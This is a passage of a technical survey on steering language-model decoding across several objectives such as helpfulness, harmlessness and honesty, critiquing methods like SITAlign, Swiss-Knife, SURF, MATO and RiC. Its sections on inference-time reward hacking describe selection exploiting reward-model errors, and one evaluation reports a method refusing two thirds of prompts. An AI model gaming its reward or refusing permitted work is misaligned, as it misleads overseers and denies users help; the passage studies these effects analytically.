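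A worst-case rule on single responses can't distinguish C from a response that scores 0.45 for helpfulness and 0.9 for harmlessness, even though that response dominates C. Qiu and colleagues analyse a smoothed version of their rule that separates such cases better.

Bargaining returns C even less often than a weighted sum does. With equal weights and τ = 0.2, CAGE's game returns A and B 38% of the time each and C 24%, while a weighted sum of the same strength returns C 28% of the time. The helpfulness party makes an offer only for A and the harmlessness party only for B, so neither makes one for C, the compromise. This could happen even if C scored 0.8 on both criteria. A weighted sum would then return C 69% of the time, but in CAGE it would be an equilibrium for neither party to offer anything, and each response would be returned one third of the time.

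### When the base model favours the compromise

C can still win under a weighted sum if the base model already gives it a higher probability than A or B. Suppose the decoder greedily picks the response with the largest product of base probability and exponential factor. At λ = 5 with equal weights, the factor is exp(2.5) ≈ 12.2 for A and B and exp(2.25) ≈ 9.5 for C. C therefore wins if its base probability is more than exp(0.25) ≈ 1.28 times that of either A or B. Base probabilities of 28% for A, 28% for B and 44% for C would be enough.

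This could easily happen with a base model that already has some safety training and tends to give guarded answers. But the required advantage grows with the strength of steering. At λ = 20, C must be 2.7 times as likely as A or B. If the weights change to 0.7 and 0.3 at λ = 5, C must be 3.5 times as likely as A. The compromise depends on the decoder staying close to the base model, so a user who strengthens the steering to get a better balance may lose it.

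### What changing the weights between steps adds

SITAlign's token-by-token rule gave A 9% of the time, C 69% and B 23% in the car example with a threshold of 0.4. Fixed weights can't do this. When the three base probabilities are equal, the exponential formula for whole responses implies

(probability of C)² = probability of A × probability of B × exp(−0.1λ).

C's probability is therefore never higher than the average of the other two, so it can't exceed one third. The token rule in Controlled Decoding has the same limit here as long as the weights stay fixed.

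SITAlign gets past the limit because it applies the threshold again after "You", when refusals can no longer make up for full answers.

How well this works depends on how the responses begin. Suppose the guarded answer opened with "Sorry", like the refusal, and only the full answer opened with "You". The decoder could meet the threshold at the first token by writing "Sorry" 55% of the time, and both remaining responses would pass after that. The user would get A 45% of the time, C 50% and B 5%, even with the scores, the threshold and the method of estimating values unchanged. At each token, the threshold applies to the average over the continuations still possible, so it protects a single response only if the choice between safe and unsafe comes late.

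The mixture that the original version of SITAlign produces also has a lower average score for helpfulness than a mixture of only A and B with the same harmlessness. It averages 0.40 for helpfulness and 0.54 for harmlessness, while a decoder that gave A 46% of the time and B 54% would average 0.46 and 0.54. Anyone who evaluates decoders by their average scores would prefer the second decoder, although it never gives the guarded answer.

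### Which methods limit averages and which limit responses

*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* justifies SITAlign with the finding that individual responses scoring above −12 are usually harmless. But the paper's optimisation problem applies the threshold to the expected value over next tokens, so an individual response can score below −12 even if the decoder solves the problem perfectly.

Son and colleagues want RMOD to prevent any critical criterion from dropping below a certain level, but its game compares averages over the possible next blocks. LARA limits average harm across prompts, and CAGE, from *Common-agency Games for Multi-Objective Test-Time Alignment*, sets no minimum.

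InferenceGuard's safety budget applies to each response, as does the safety filter in the best-of-N decoder that Wachi and colleagues studied. *DARC* (2026) also limits each response. Its decoder picks the candidate with the lowest estimated disagreement among those whose estimated value is high enough. The paper proves that this choice is always Pareto-optimal among the candidates, and that some weighted sum would make the same choice if the response lies on the better-scoring edge of the convex hull, the smallest convex shape that contains all the candidates' scores. In the car example, the hull is a triangle, and C is the corner on its low-scoring side, below the straight line from A to B. A limit on single responses can select responses like C, which no weighted sum would choose.

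This advantage depends on accurate scores for individual responses. Averaging cancels some of a reward model's random errors, while picking the response with the highest minimum score can select for them. In RMOD's experiments, best-of-16 did worse when it selected by worst-case reward than when it weighted the rewards equally.

### Whether real fronts are concave

Gu and colleagues say only that concave fronts "may arise" when developers align a model to several criteria. They define their goal in terms of average rewards, for which a sufficiently flexible model has no concave front. But their method selects training responses one at a time, and their objection to weighted sums is valid there because a weighted sum would miss some good compromises in the data.

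*Evolutionary Soups* asserts more firmly that weighted sums miss concave regions. It searches for ways to merge tuned models by trial and selection instead of maximising a weighted sum, so it could in principle find such regions. But its results for helpfulness and safety on the BeaverTails data suggest a different explanation. On a scale from 0 to 1, MOD scored 0.98 for helpfulness with all the weight on helpfulness, and 0.96 for safety with all the weight on safety. Even if each extreme scored zero on the other criterion, its equal-weight score would be at least 0.48. MOD's equal mixture scored 0.46, so choosing at random between the two extremes would have done better on average.

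That is a dent in MOD's curve, but the true front has none there. Evolutionary Soups scored 0.61 at equal weights, and its results at other weights suggest that its extremes would score only about 0.51. On a concave front, no compromise could beat the better extreme, so the front it found bulges outward at that point. The 2024 MOD experiments show the same kind of dent, since one of the original models had a higher weighted score than the mixture at all ten mixed weightings.

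The paper also reports that Evolutionary Soups has a smaller average worst-case shortfall (0.14) than rewarded soups (0.19) or MOD (0.20), and takes this as a sign that the method covers concave regions. But any front that lies further out would have a smaller shortfall, whatever its shape.

Zhong and colleagues found smooth, outward-bulging fronts for helpfulness and harmlessness on the same data, with three random seeds for one of their two base models. But they mostly trained with weighted sums, which would have missed any concave part. Their comparison of weighted sums with the Tchebycheff rule, both trained with DPO, is a better test. The weighted sum had a slightly larger hypervolume on both base models (0.322 versus 0.317 on one and 0.337 versus 0.334 on the other), whereas large concave regions should have given the Tchebycheff rule an advantage. This comparison measured how accurately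 each model ranked pairs of answers, so it is weak evidence about the rewards of generated text.

*A Tale of Two Problems* (2026) reports that weighted sums explored the front irregularly when used to choose how much each part of the training data should count. It attributes this to the problem being highly non-convex, with billions of parameters. But this non-convexity concerns how the loss depends on the parameters. It can make training stop at a poor solution without making the set of achievable averages concave.

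None of these papers measures how often a prompt has a good response that no weights would select. A researcher could do so by drawing a few hundred responses to each prompt, scoring them on both criteria and checking which undominated responses win under some weighting. As a rough guide, if 256 responses had independent scores spread evenly over a square, about six would be undominated, and weights could select four or five of them. If the criteria conflicted so that the two scores could never add up to more than 1, and the responses were spread evenly below that line, about 27 would be undominated, and weights could select only about five.

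## Whether changing the weights changes the text as asked

Three criteria may not count equally even when a user gives them equal weight, because reward models trained separately have no common unit. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a gap in scores reflects how consistently annotators agreed about a criterion, not how much the difference matters to the user. Training settings can also stretch or shrink the scores.

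### Why equal weights can have unequal effects

A criterion affects the decoder's choice only if its scores differ between candidates. Each score can be split into two parts:

score = average for the batch of candidates + standard deviation × standardised score.

Each criterion's average score is the same for every candidate, so it doesn't affect which one wins. The rest of the weighted sum adds up each criterion's standardised score multiplied by its weight and its standard deviation, so a criterion's influence is its weight times the spread of its scores.

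*Swiss-Knife* (September 2026) measures this effect for three scorers. Each scorer is a copy of a 7B model with a small adapter tuned for one criterion, and its score is how much more likely the adapter makes a piece of text, averaged over the tokens. In a typical batch of candidates, the standard deviation of the scores was 0.0050 for harmlessness, 0.0035 for helpfulness and 0.0008 for honesty. With equal weights, harmlessness would get 52% of the influence, helpfulness 39% and honesty 9%. To make them count equally, a user would have to enter weights of roughly 12%, 16% and 72%, and would need these measurements to work that out.

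Even these shares are a simplification, because they ignore correlations between the criteria. If honest candidates also tend to be helpful, the helpfulness score will favour honest ones too.

### Standardising the scores

The Swiss-Knife decoder rescales the scores before adding them. It writes a response in short steps and repeats this procedure at each one:

1. A 3B model, called the drafter, proposes seven continuations.
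2. The three adapters score each continuation.
3. For each criterion, the decoder subtracts the batch average and divides by the batch's standard deviation. It then applies the user's weights and adds the results.
4. The continuations meet in pairs over five rounds, and each gains or loses rating points as chess players do.
5. The decoder samples one continuation, with better odds for those with high ratings and high weighted scores.

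A theorem in the paper shows that the units of the scores no longer matter after step 3. Multiplying all of one criterion's scores by ten, or adding a constant to them, has no effect, and each criterion enters the sum with exactly the weight the user chose.

Standardising the scores doesn't make one standard deviation of harmlessness worth as much to the user as one of helpfulness. Suppose the prompt asks for a soup recipe and all seven continuations are safe. The small differences in their harmlessness scores are then mostly noise, but standardising stretches them until they count as much as real differences in helpfulness. If one continuation is disastrous, standardising instead shrinks the difference, because no score in a batch of seven can be more than about 2.4 standard deviations below the average. A weight of 0.3 therefore gives harmlessness the same share of the influence at every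 step, whether or not any continuation is dangerous.

Taking the average and spread from a fixed set of examples keeps harmlessness scores that barely differ close together, which avoids the soup problem. *Quark Medical Alignment* (2026) describes this approach for training a medical model, where yes-or-no checks have to be added to scores with a much wider range. It fixes the average and spread because statistics computed during training drift as the model changes. It also cuts off extreme values, so a disastrous response would still have limited influence.

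*MPO* (2025) reports that most work on several objectives normalises rewards in some way, and that this is especially important for worst-case rules. The choice of method may matter less than whether rewards are normalised at all. Lee and colleagues got similar trade-offs from rescaling by each reward's known minimum and maximum and from scoring each sample against the rest of its batch. However, they tested this in training, where a batch covers many prompts, whereas a decoder's batch contains only alternatives for the same point in one answer.

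### Comparing candidates in pairs

In step 4, the probability that one continuation beats another depends on the gap between their scores divided by their combined uncertainty. With a gap of 1 and a combined uncertainty of 1, the higher-scoring continuation has an 84% chance of winning. If the uncertainty is 3, its chance falls to 63%. The user's criteria make up only half of the gap. The other half comes from the probability the drafter assigns to each continuation, which keeps the text fluent.

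The reason to use pairwise comparison and sampling is that reward models make mistakes. If the two best scores are nearly tied, a tiny error can make a decoder that always takes the top score switch to a different continuation. The stability theorem in *Swiss-Knife* shows that with pairwise comparison and sampling, a small error can change the selection probabilities only a little.

Most of this protection comes from the sampling. A lemma in the paper's proof gives the same kind of guarantee for a decoder that samples directly from the scores, without comparing pairs. The theorem limits only how much an error changes the choice, so if the adapters always overrate a certain phrase, the decoder will keep favouring it.

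Stability also weakens steering, because changing the user's weights affects the decoder by changing the scores, and a rule that hardly reacts to errors in the scores will hardly react to this change. The settings used in the experiments made the final choice quite random. If the seven scores were evenly spaced and the ratings agreed with them, the best continuation would win about 23% of the time and the worst about 8%, compared with 14% for a random pick. This preference is weak, though it can add up over many steps.

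### The test with seven weightings

The evaluation used 120 prompts, 40 each for helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty. Every method answered all of them at seven weightings: all the weight on one criterion, half each on two, and equal weights on all three. A 32B Qwen model, from the same family as the models being tested, rated the answers. The balanced score is the harmonic mean of quality, safety and honesty, so it falls sharply if any of the three is low.

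| Method | Quality | Safety | Honesty | Balanced score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Swiss-Knife* | 0.800 | 0.964 | 0.677 | 0.797 |
| Unsteered 7B model | 0.696 | 0.975 | 0.651 | 0.750 |
| Best-of-N (7 responses) | 0.674 | 0.977 | 0.651 | 0.742 |
| Rewarded soups | 0.650 | 0.964 | 0.602 | 0.708 |
| ARGS | 0.607 | 0.972 | 0.586 | 0.685 |
| MOD | 0.348 | 0.991 | 0.410 | 0.474 |

Each of the four earlier steering methods in the table used more computation than the unsteered model and got a lower balanced score.

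MOD did worst because it refused 66.6% of the prompts. Only a third of the prompts came from the harmlessness set, so it must have refused at least about half of the others. The implementation is suspect. With all the weight on helpfulness, MOD and rewarded soups should both run only the helpfulness model. If both used the same adapters, their scores should be about equal at that setting, but quality was 0.714 for rewarded soups and 0.363 for MOD.

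The balanced score is also a strange measure for a method meant to follow the user's weights. With all the weight on harmlessness, rewarded soups gave its safest answers, but their low quality reduced its balanced score. At equal weights, where the user does want balance, rewarded soups scored 0.763 and the unsteered model 0.753.

Best-of-N does poorly even allowing for this objection. With all the weight on helpfulness, choosing the best of seven responses gave a quality of 0.676, no better than the unsteered model's average of 0.696. If the helpfulness adapter's scores had tracked the judge's ratings even loosely, choosing by them should have raised quality, and correct weighting can't make up for scores that don't track those ratings.

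Swiss-Knife had the highest balanced score at all seven weightings, but the researchers didn't test its drafter alone. Swiss-Knife's text comes from the drafter, a 3B model trained to follow instructions, while the unsteered model in the table is the 7B model. Since the final choice is close to random, much of the gain may come from the drafter and not from steering.

The researchers also ran the decoder without standardising, on half the prompts. The balanced score, calculated for each response separately, fell by 0.217, from 0.741 to 0.524. Honesty fell by 0.246 and quality by 0.196, while safety hardly changed. This fits the measured spreads, which imply that unequal scales should lower honesty most and harmlessness least.

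But in this decoder, standardising also puts the tournament ratings and the adapters' scores on the same scale in the final step. Without it, the ratings counted 524 times as much, and the decoder probably picked whatever the drafter gave the highest probability. The researchers acknowledge that they didn't separate the two effects, so the 0.217 doesn't measure the harm from unequal reward scales alone.

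### How closely the text followed the weights

The researchers measured steering by comparing each criterion's weight with its score. Over the three criteria and seven weightings, the rank correlation was 0.21, where 1 would mean that a higher weight always brought a higher score. With only 21 points, a correlation that size could easily be chance (p = 0.36). The scores changed little even between the extreme weightings. Each cell in the table gives the scores for quality, safety and honesty.

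| All the weight on | *Swiss-Knife* | Rewarded soups |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.799, 0.955, 0.651 | 0.714, 0.910, 0.538 |
| Honesty | 0.787, 0.965, 0.649 | 0.700, 0.940, 0.598 |
| Harmlessness | 0.799, 0.973, 0.680 | 0.408, 0.998, 0.483 |

Swiss-Knife produced slightly less honest text when all the weight was on honesty than when all the weight was on harmlessness. Its balanced score varied by 0.028 across the seven weightings, compared with 0.030 for the unsteered model, which ignores the weights.

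The paper's separate correlations for the three criteria seem to pair two of the weights with the wrong scores. The printed values match the paper's results only if the honesty weight is paired with the safety score and the harmlessness weight with the honesty score. With the pairs corrected, the correlation is about 0.2 for helpfulness, 0.7 for harmlessness and −0.1 for honesty. The overall correlation rises to only about 0.26, which is still not significant.

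The same calculation for rewarded soups, which averages parameters, gives 0.71 for helpfulness, 0.95 for harmlessness and 0.15 for honesty. On two of the three criteria, rewarded soups followed the user's weights much better than the decoder that won the comparison, although its text was worse.

### When the weights have something to decide

Part of the explanation may be that the criteria seldom conflicted. Tsoi and Dönmez (2026), in *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, studied this with MODPO, which trains a separate model for each weighting, and measured how often two criteria favoured different answers in the training data. Helpfulness and correctness did so 3% of the time in HelpSteer, a dataset with human ratings, and training improved both at every weight. Helpfulness and brevity did so 77% of the time, and changing the weight gave a clear trade-off. When two criteria agree, a user may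 lose nothing if changing the weight has no visible effect.

Helpfulness and harmlessness do conflict on dangerous requests. In another experiment, Tsoi and Dönmez used PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset with many such requests, and answers became more helpful but less harmless on average as they raised the helpfulness weight. DeAL's human annotators had found the same trade-off during decoding. In the *Swiss-Knife* test, only a third of the prompts came from the harmlessness set, so changing the weights could make little difference on most prompts.

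Decoding settings can also make two preferences appear to conflict when they don't. On UltraFeedback, GPT-4's ratings for helpfulness and truthfulness mostly agreed, but training lowered truthfulness at every weight. The tuned models wrote answers of up to about 970 words, and nearly all the answers contained repeated phrases. When Tsoi and Dönmez generated the answers again with a penalty on repetition, the answers were less than half as long and both scores rose by 0.10 to 0.15. They conclude that the weight does steer the model but is "not a promise", because the same weight can have a different effect with other data or decoding settings. Their results come from one training run per model, and reward models did all the scoring.

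*MATO* (2026) gives examples of finer control during decoding. With equal weights on informativeness and conciseness, the decoder's estimates of both rewards rose together during generation. With weights of 0.2 on evidence and 0.8 on implications, the two estimates started close together, and then the one for implications became higher. These are individual cases, and the decoder was optimising these same estimates, so the examples show that the optimisation worked but not whether a reader would notice the difference.

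*Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) tests whether the reward model itself responds to changed preferences, a step before any effect on the text. Its reward model takes examples of the desired behaviour instead of numerical weights. As the share of examples that favoured answering rose from 0 to 100%, the model got steadily better at recognising when to respond and worse at recognising when to refuse. This shows smooth control over how the reward model ranks answers, but it doesn't establish whether decoded text would change in the same way.

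A poorly chosen measure can miss good control as well as bad. *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning* (2026) compares game-playing programs that take weights as input. A measure based on the angle between weights and results showed only marginal differences between the programs, while the rank correlation clearly separated them. The rank correlation also showed, as hypervolume would not, that one objective in the game Snake got worse as its weight rose. The paper suggests this may be due to a flaw in the reward.

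### Why even steps in weight give uneven steps in outcome

Moving a weight from 0.9 to 0.8 may change the text much less than moving it from 0.6 to 0.5, even when the scores are perfect and on a common scale. The car example shows this when the exponential formula is applied exactly at λ = 5.

| Weight on helpfulness | Average helpfulness |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.96 |
| 0.9 | 0.93 |
| 0.8 | 0.88 |
| 0.7 | 0.79 |
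| 0.6 | 0.66 |
| 0.5 | 0.49 |

The last step changes helpfulness six times as much as the first. A user who wanted a result halfway between the two ends of the table would naturally try a weight of 0.75, which gives a result of 0.84. The halfway result is 0.72, which requires a weight of about 0.64.

Jiang, Huang and Chen (2026), in *SURF*, explain the unevenness by treating the weight as a dial that moves a point along the Pareto front. They derive the point's speed for a model that chooses among a fixed set of responses under a KL penalty. Apart from a factor that changes slowly with the weight, the speed is

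λ × variance of (first reward − second reward),

where the variance is taken over the responses the steered model currently gives. With all the weight on helpfulness, the model nearly always gives the full answer. The gap between the rewards then hardly varies, and a small change in weight has little to act on. Near equal weights, the model gives full answers and refusals about equally often, and the same change in weight shifts many responses from one to the other.

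Stronger steering makes the effect of changing the weight more abrupt. At λ = 20, average helpfulness falls only from 1.00 to 0.96 as the weight goes from 1.0 to 0.6, then drops to 0.49 at a weight of 0.5.

The SURF method corrects for this by spacing the weights unevenly. It starts with evenly spaced weights, trains a model for each and measures the distance between neighbouring results. It then adjusts the weights to space the results evenly, continues training and repeats the process. Jiang and colleagues prove, for two criteria and under fairly strong smoothness conditions, that the estimated map from weights to results approaches the true one, up to an error that shrinks with the square of the number of steps along the front.

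A language-model experiment with SURF trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct to summarise Reddit posts, with rewards for quality and faithfulness. With evenly spaced weights, the largest step between neighbouring results was 5.89 times the smallest, and SURF reduced this ratio to 2.93. The improvement is plausible but noisy. The 2.93 figure has a standard deviation of 5.35, because each of the ten measurements used only 64 prompts.

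SURF changes how developers choose weights for training, but its idea would also suit a decoder well. A developer could run the decoder at several weights on sample prompts, record the average scores, and rescale the weight setting so that equal steps move the scores by equal distances. This would require no training. The rescaled setting would be right only on average, since a weight that makes little difference on one prompt may make a large difference on another. Measuring distance between scores also assumes that they use comparable units. If harmlessness scores were ten times as large, SURF would space the results almost entirely by harmlessness.

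### When a higher score means worse text

Even if the weights control the scores, choosing responses by an imperfect score can make the text worse. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues compare this with the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who overestimated the item's value most (*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, 2025). With more candidates, the top-scoring response is more likely to be one that the reward model overrates.

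Suppose 95% of responses have scores that match their true quality, spread evenly from 0 to 0.95. The other 5% are worthless but get the highest scores. With Best-of-N, average quality is then

N/(N + 1) × 0.95^(N + 1).

The first factor is the benefit of choosing from more responses, and the second reflects the growing risk that they include a worthless one. Quality rises from 0.45 with one response to 0.62 with four, then falls to 0.39 with 16 and 0.04 with 64, even though the average score keeps rising.

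Khalaf and colleagues prove that for Best-of-N and similar methods, true quality can change direction at most once as selection gets stronger. It can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. Once quality has peaked, therefore, drawing more responses won't raise it again. They call the result the "inevitability" of reward hacking, which overstates it, since quality doesn't have to decline.

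The test used small reward models trained to imitate a larger one, whose scores stood in for true quality. In some runs, with a quarter of the training labels deliberately wrong, true quality rose and then fell as the number of responses grew. The proposed remedy is to choose among the responses at random, with better odds for higher scores, and to tune how strongly the odds favour higher scores. The tuning requires true quality ratings for a sample of responses.

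Accuracy can also rise and then fall when there is an objectively right answer, as *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) finds for Best-of-N on GSM8k, a set of school maths problems, as N grows. The paper's alternative applies pessimism, the reinforcement learning principle of discounting high estimates that rest on little evidence. With this method, accuracy keeps improving as N grows.

In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) defend Best-of-N, provided N is well chosen. They measure success by how often people would prefer the chosen response to an ordinary one from the base model. The possible loss from exploiting the reward model's errors grows roughly as N × ε, where ε is the probability that the reward model and people's true preferences disagree about two random responses. They prove that, up to a logarithmic factor, no other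 way of choosing among sampled responses has a better worst-case guarantee.

The guarantee is useful only if the reward model is accurate. The safety reward model that Mudgal and colleagues used disagreed with human rankings on 30% of pairs. Noisy annotators explain some of that, but if ε were really 0.3, the bound would exceed 1 with just four responses, making it uninformative.

To fix this, Sriraman and Block also propose choosing at random from a fixed top fraction of the responses, which is easy to add to an existing decoder. In the example above, choosing from the top quarter gives an average quality of about 0.68, however large N becomes. The developer still has to pick the fraction, and choosing from the top 5% would return only worthless responses.

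### Whether several rewards help

Using several reward models for the same criterion can reduce errors, because their independent mistakes partly cancel while the quality they all measure doesn't. Khalaf and colleagues list such ensembles among existing remedies and describe their success as mixed. This benefit may not carry over to reward models for different criteria, because their true scores can cancel too.

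Suppose two criteria have equal weights and equally spread true scores, and each reward model adds an independent error with a quarter of the true scores' variance. Errors then make up 20% of the variance in one model's scores. When the two models' scores are combined, the errors' share depends on how the criteria are related.

| Correlation between the two criteria | Share of variation due to errors |
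|---|---|
| 0.5 | 14% |
| 0 | 20% |
| −0.5 | 33% |
| −0.8 | 56% |

When the criteria conflict, responses that are good on one tend to be bad on the other, so most have similar totals. The errors in the rewards don't cancel in the same way, so they determine more of the choices. By this calculation, adding a second reward helps when the criteria agree and hurts when they conflict, which is when a user most needs the weights to work.

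Errors with a common cause are worse because they add up. If both reward models overrate long answers, for example, and the correlation between the criteria is −0.5, the share rises from 33% to 50%. The repetitive answers in Tsoi and Dönmez's experiments, and the longer replies that Mudgal and colleagues got by selecting for safety alone, suggest that shared errors are common. Standardising can add to the problem when the candidates are about equally good on a criterion, because it enlarges the remaining noise.

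A second reward can still offset errors in the first. If the helpfulness model scores confident nonsense too highly, a low honesty score may prevent that response from being selected, unless the helpfulness error is large enough to outweigh it.

The uncertainty discount in Swiss-Knife should help here by giving less influence to unreliable scores. The researchers tested this by randomly swapping the uncertainty estimates among the candidates, so that each score got a discount meant for another. Results on harmlessness prompts were no worse. Removing the estimates made results slightly worse, so some discounting helped, but not by identifying the unreliable scores. They argue that their estimate measures how sure an adapter is of the next word, which has little to do with whether its score is right.

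Developers need some ratings of true quality to find where the scores are wrong, as in the tuning method of Khalaf and colleagues. With several criteria, the best number of responses may differ between weightings, because each combined score has its own errors. If people rated a sample of responses on each criterion separately, a developer could combine those ratings using any weights and find the best number of responses for each weighting, without collecting new ratings every time a user changed the weights.

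## How decoding compares with prompting and retraining

A user who wants a helpful, harmless and brief answer can ask for one in the prompt. A developer can train one model that takes a weight for each preference as input and then decodes normally. If either method works as well as a steered decoder, the need to serve several preferences is no reason to build a steered decoder.

### Stating the criteria in the prompt

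Prompts can express some preferences that weights can't. In the car example, no weighted sum ranks the guarded answer C first, but a user can ask for general advice that leaves out anything useful to a thief. Instructions can also be conditional, such as "be brief unless there is a safety risk", whereas a fixed weight on brevity applies equally to every prompt. However, the result depends on how the model interprets the instructions. It may overlook one of them, and "70% helpfulness" has no definite meaning as an instruction.

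*MATO* compares its decoder with other methods, including plain prompting, on 945 questions. Each question came with four equally important preferences stated in words, such as vivid imagery or a certain level of background knowledge. GPT-4o scored every answer from 1 to 5 on each preference, and the table gives the average scores. OPAD and MATO are decoders that strengthen the effect of instructions. OPAD uses one prompt containing all the preferences, while MATO also uses a separate prompt for each.

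| Base model | No preferences given | Preferences in the prompt | OPAD | MATO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 2.58 | 2.78 | 2.97 | 2.99 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2.78 | 3.07 | 2.99 | 3.23 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.36 | 3.97 | 4.03 | 4.08 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.66 | 4.19 | 4.28 | 4.30 |
| Qwen3-32B | 3.81 | 4.24 | 4.57 | 4.63 |

Prompting alone produced more than 80% of MATO's improvement with the two 8B models and about half with the smallest and largest models. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored the answers from the four smaller models, MATO's lead over prompting was 0.02 to 0.14 points, compared with 0.11 to 0.21 when GPT-4o scored them.

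Prompting did worse at fine control. In another test, the researchers wrote weights for helpfulness and humour into the prompt and varied them in steps of 0.2. The answers scored well on both criteria but were unevenly spread along the Pareto front, so a user could get a good answer but could not choose the balance between the two.

### Decoders that take criteria in words

Fu, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Decoding-time Controllability*, turn instructions into token scores by giving the model two prompts for each criterion. The expert prompt asks for the quality and the adversarial prompt asks for its opposite. A token suits the criterion if it is more likely under the expert prompt. The decoder weights these comparisons and adds them:

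new probability of a token ∝ w₁ × expert₁ / adversarial₁ + w₂ × expert₂ / adversarial₂ + …

Ratios can favour strange tokens. A token with a probability of 1% under the expert prompt and 0.1% under the adversarial prompt gets a ratio of 10, while one with 50% and 40% gets only 1.25. The decoder therefore considers only tokens that are at least a tenth as likely as the top token under the expert prompt, which would exclude the first token.

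The method still needs reward models to create the prompts. The base model answers some sample questions, and a reward model ranks the answers. The base model is then given the best answers as examples and generates more like them, and the process is repeated with the worst. After a few rounds, GPT-4 is given the answers from both extremes and writes an instruction to encourage each kind.

Fu and colleagues tested this method on Phi-2 and Llama 2 7B and got a range of trade-offs between helpfulness and harmlessness from a single model. Their closest test to plain prompting described each criterion with one keyword and gave worse trade-offs. The method also helped less when a model had already been trained with reinforcement learning. On HH-RLHF, it raised the helpfulness score of the original Llama 2 7B from 0.47 to 1.03, but it raised the score of a version tuned only for helpfulness from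 2.68 to 2.86.

MATO needs no reward models at all. It scores a token by how much an instruction changes the token's probability:

reward = β × log(probability with the instruction / probability without it).

This method applies the exponential formula in reverse, as MOD does, but uses an instructed model in place of a tuned one. The paper tested this substitution by checking whether these rewards ranked the criteria in the same order as GPT-4o and Claude did. The rankings agreed 66% to 72% of the time.

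The decoder adds up each criterion's rewards over the text so far and adjusts the weights before choosing the next token:

new weight ∝ user's weight × exp(−total so far / τ).

Much as in RMOD, a criterion gains weight when the text so far has scored poorly on it, but here the weights start from the user's choices. Those choices can quickly lose their influence. With τ = 1, the setting in the experiments, weights of 0.8 and 0.2 become equal once the first criterion's total is 1.4 higher than the second's. Totals can grow with the length of the text, so an early imbalance can affect the weights for a long time. On 100 questions, a version that gradually discounted older tokens raised the average score from 2.76 to 2.88. According to the paper, the rewards also have no common zero point, which can distort comparisons between criteria.

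MATO computes the next token's probabilities by multiplying the model's predictions under the separate instructions, each raised to the power of its weight. It multiplies the result by the prediction under one prompt that contains everything. It then makes 80 small updates that push the probabilities away from those of the uninstructed model. With the paper's settings, these updates come close to squaring the combined probabilities and dividing by the uninstructed ones, which roughly doubles the effect of the instructions on the log-probabilities.

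With only four criteria, this amplification seems to matter more than treating the criteria separately. OPAD, which amplifies a single prompt, came within 0.06 points of MATO on four of the five models. The results are different with more preferences.

| Number of preferences | In the prompt | OPAD | MATO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.31 | 4.33 | 4.33 |
| 4 | 4.15 | 4.28 | 4.30 |
| 6 | 3.51 | 3.65 | 3.88 |
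| 8 | 3.10 | 3.15 | 3.36 |
| 10 | 2.97 | 2.99 | 3.15 |

With two preferences, the three methods perform about equally. From six upwards, amplifying one prompt helps less and less, and tracking each preference separately adds about 0.2 points. There is therefore some evidence that serving several preferences benefits from a special decoder, but only for users with long lists. MATO took 0.16 seconds per token with two preferences and 0.56 with ten, or 0.12 to 0.15 when it processed the instructions in parallel, compared with 0.06 for prompting. The researchers suggest that prompting may be better for two to four preferences when speed matters.

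### One small classifier for many criteria

Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *CLIPer*, reduce the cost of adding criteria by using a single classifier with 160 million parameters to guide a 7B model. It has six labels: elementary level, PhD level, concise, verbose, playful and harsh. For every possible next token, it estimates how well the text would fit each label. If a user wants a concise and playful answer, the decoder uses

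new probability of a token ∝ base probability × P(concise)^α₁ × P(playful)^α₂,

where α₁ and α₂ set the strength of each preference. One run of the classifier covers every token and label, so asking for three qualities takes hardly any longer than asking for one.

Su and colleagues also describe the amount of training as constant, because there is only one classifier. But each label needs its own examples, which they made by having a model write 16 answers and a reward model pick the best, so adding a label would require more examples and more training. Multiplying the label probabilities also assumes that the qualities are independent, but the classifier's probabilities must add up to one across the labels, so it can't rate a text as both certainly concise and certainly playful.

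CLIPer won 83% of comparisons against the model given no preferences when serving one preference, 72% when serving two and 83% when serving three. Against the same model with the preferences in its prompt, it won 53%, 50% and 53%.

Even these narrow wins may depend on the prompt. In preliminary tests, CLIPer won about half its comparisons with prompting when α was only 0.05, where the classifier hardly changes the probabilities. A model that wasn't given the preferences should have lost most of these comparisons, so CLIPer's base model probably also had them in its prompt. If so, the win rates measure the classifier's improvement over prompting alone, which is small.

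A small human study was more favourable to CLIPer. Six PhD students compared answers to 50 questions, without knowing which method produced each answer, and preferred CLIPer to prompting 65.3% of the time. The study covered only one combination of preferences (elementary, playful and concise).

Su and colleagues' better argument for a classifier is that people can't always describe what they want in a prompt, but a classifier can learn it from examples of answers they liked. Their experiments don't test this advantage, because all six labels are easy to put into words.

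### Training one model to accept weights

Rewards-in-Context (RiC) takes the weight of each criterion in its prompt, as does the single model that Lee and colleagues trained. RiC learns from examples whose prompts include the criteria and their weights. *MATO* compares its resource use with that of other methods on Qwen3-8B.

| Method | Training hours | Seconds per token |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning for each weighting (MORLHF) | 143.8 | 0.05 |
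| MOD | 131.4 | 0.12 |
| RiC | 3.4 | 0.05 |
| MATO | 0 | 0.16 |

RiC takes 0.11 seconds less per token than MATO. If the hardware was comparable, this saving makes up for RiC's training time after about 111,000 tokens, or some 560 answers of 200 tokens each, which a busy service would generate quickly.

The three trained methods also followed weights for helpfulness and humour more smoothly than prompting did, but their scores were generally lower. The researchers suspect a mismatch between training and test data, and show examples of trained models exploiting weaknesses in the reward models. The training data may be part of the problem, because HH-RLHF dates from 2022 and imitating its answers could easily make a newer model worse. RiC might do better with examples written by the model itself.

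Its other limitation, which is harder to avoid, is that training fixes the prompt format and the list of criteria, so adding a criterion requires retraining, as Fu and colleagues point out. They also got better trade-offs by combining their contrastive prompts with RiC than with RiC alone. A developer could therefore train for the common criteria and add a rare one during decoding.

### Mixing policies instead of rewards

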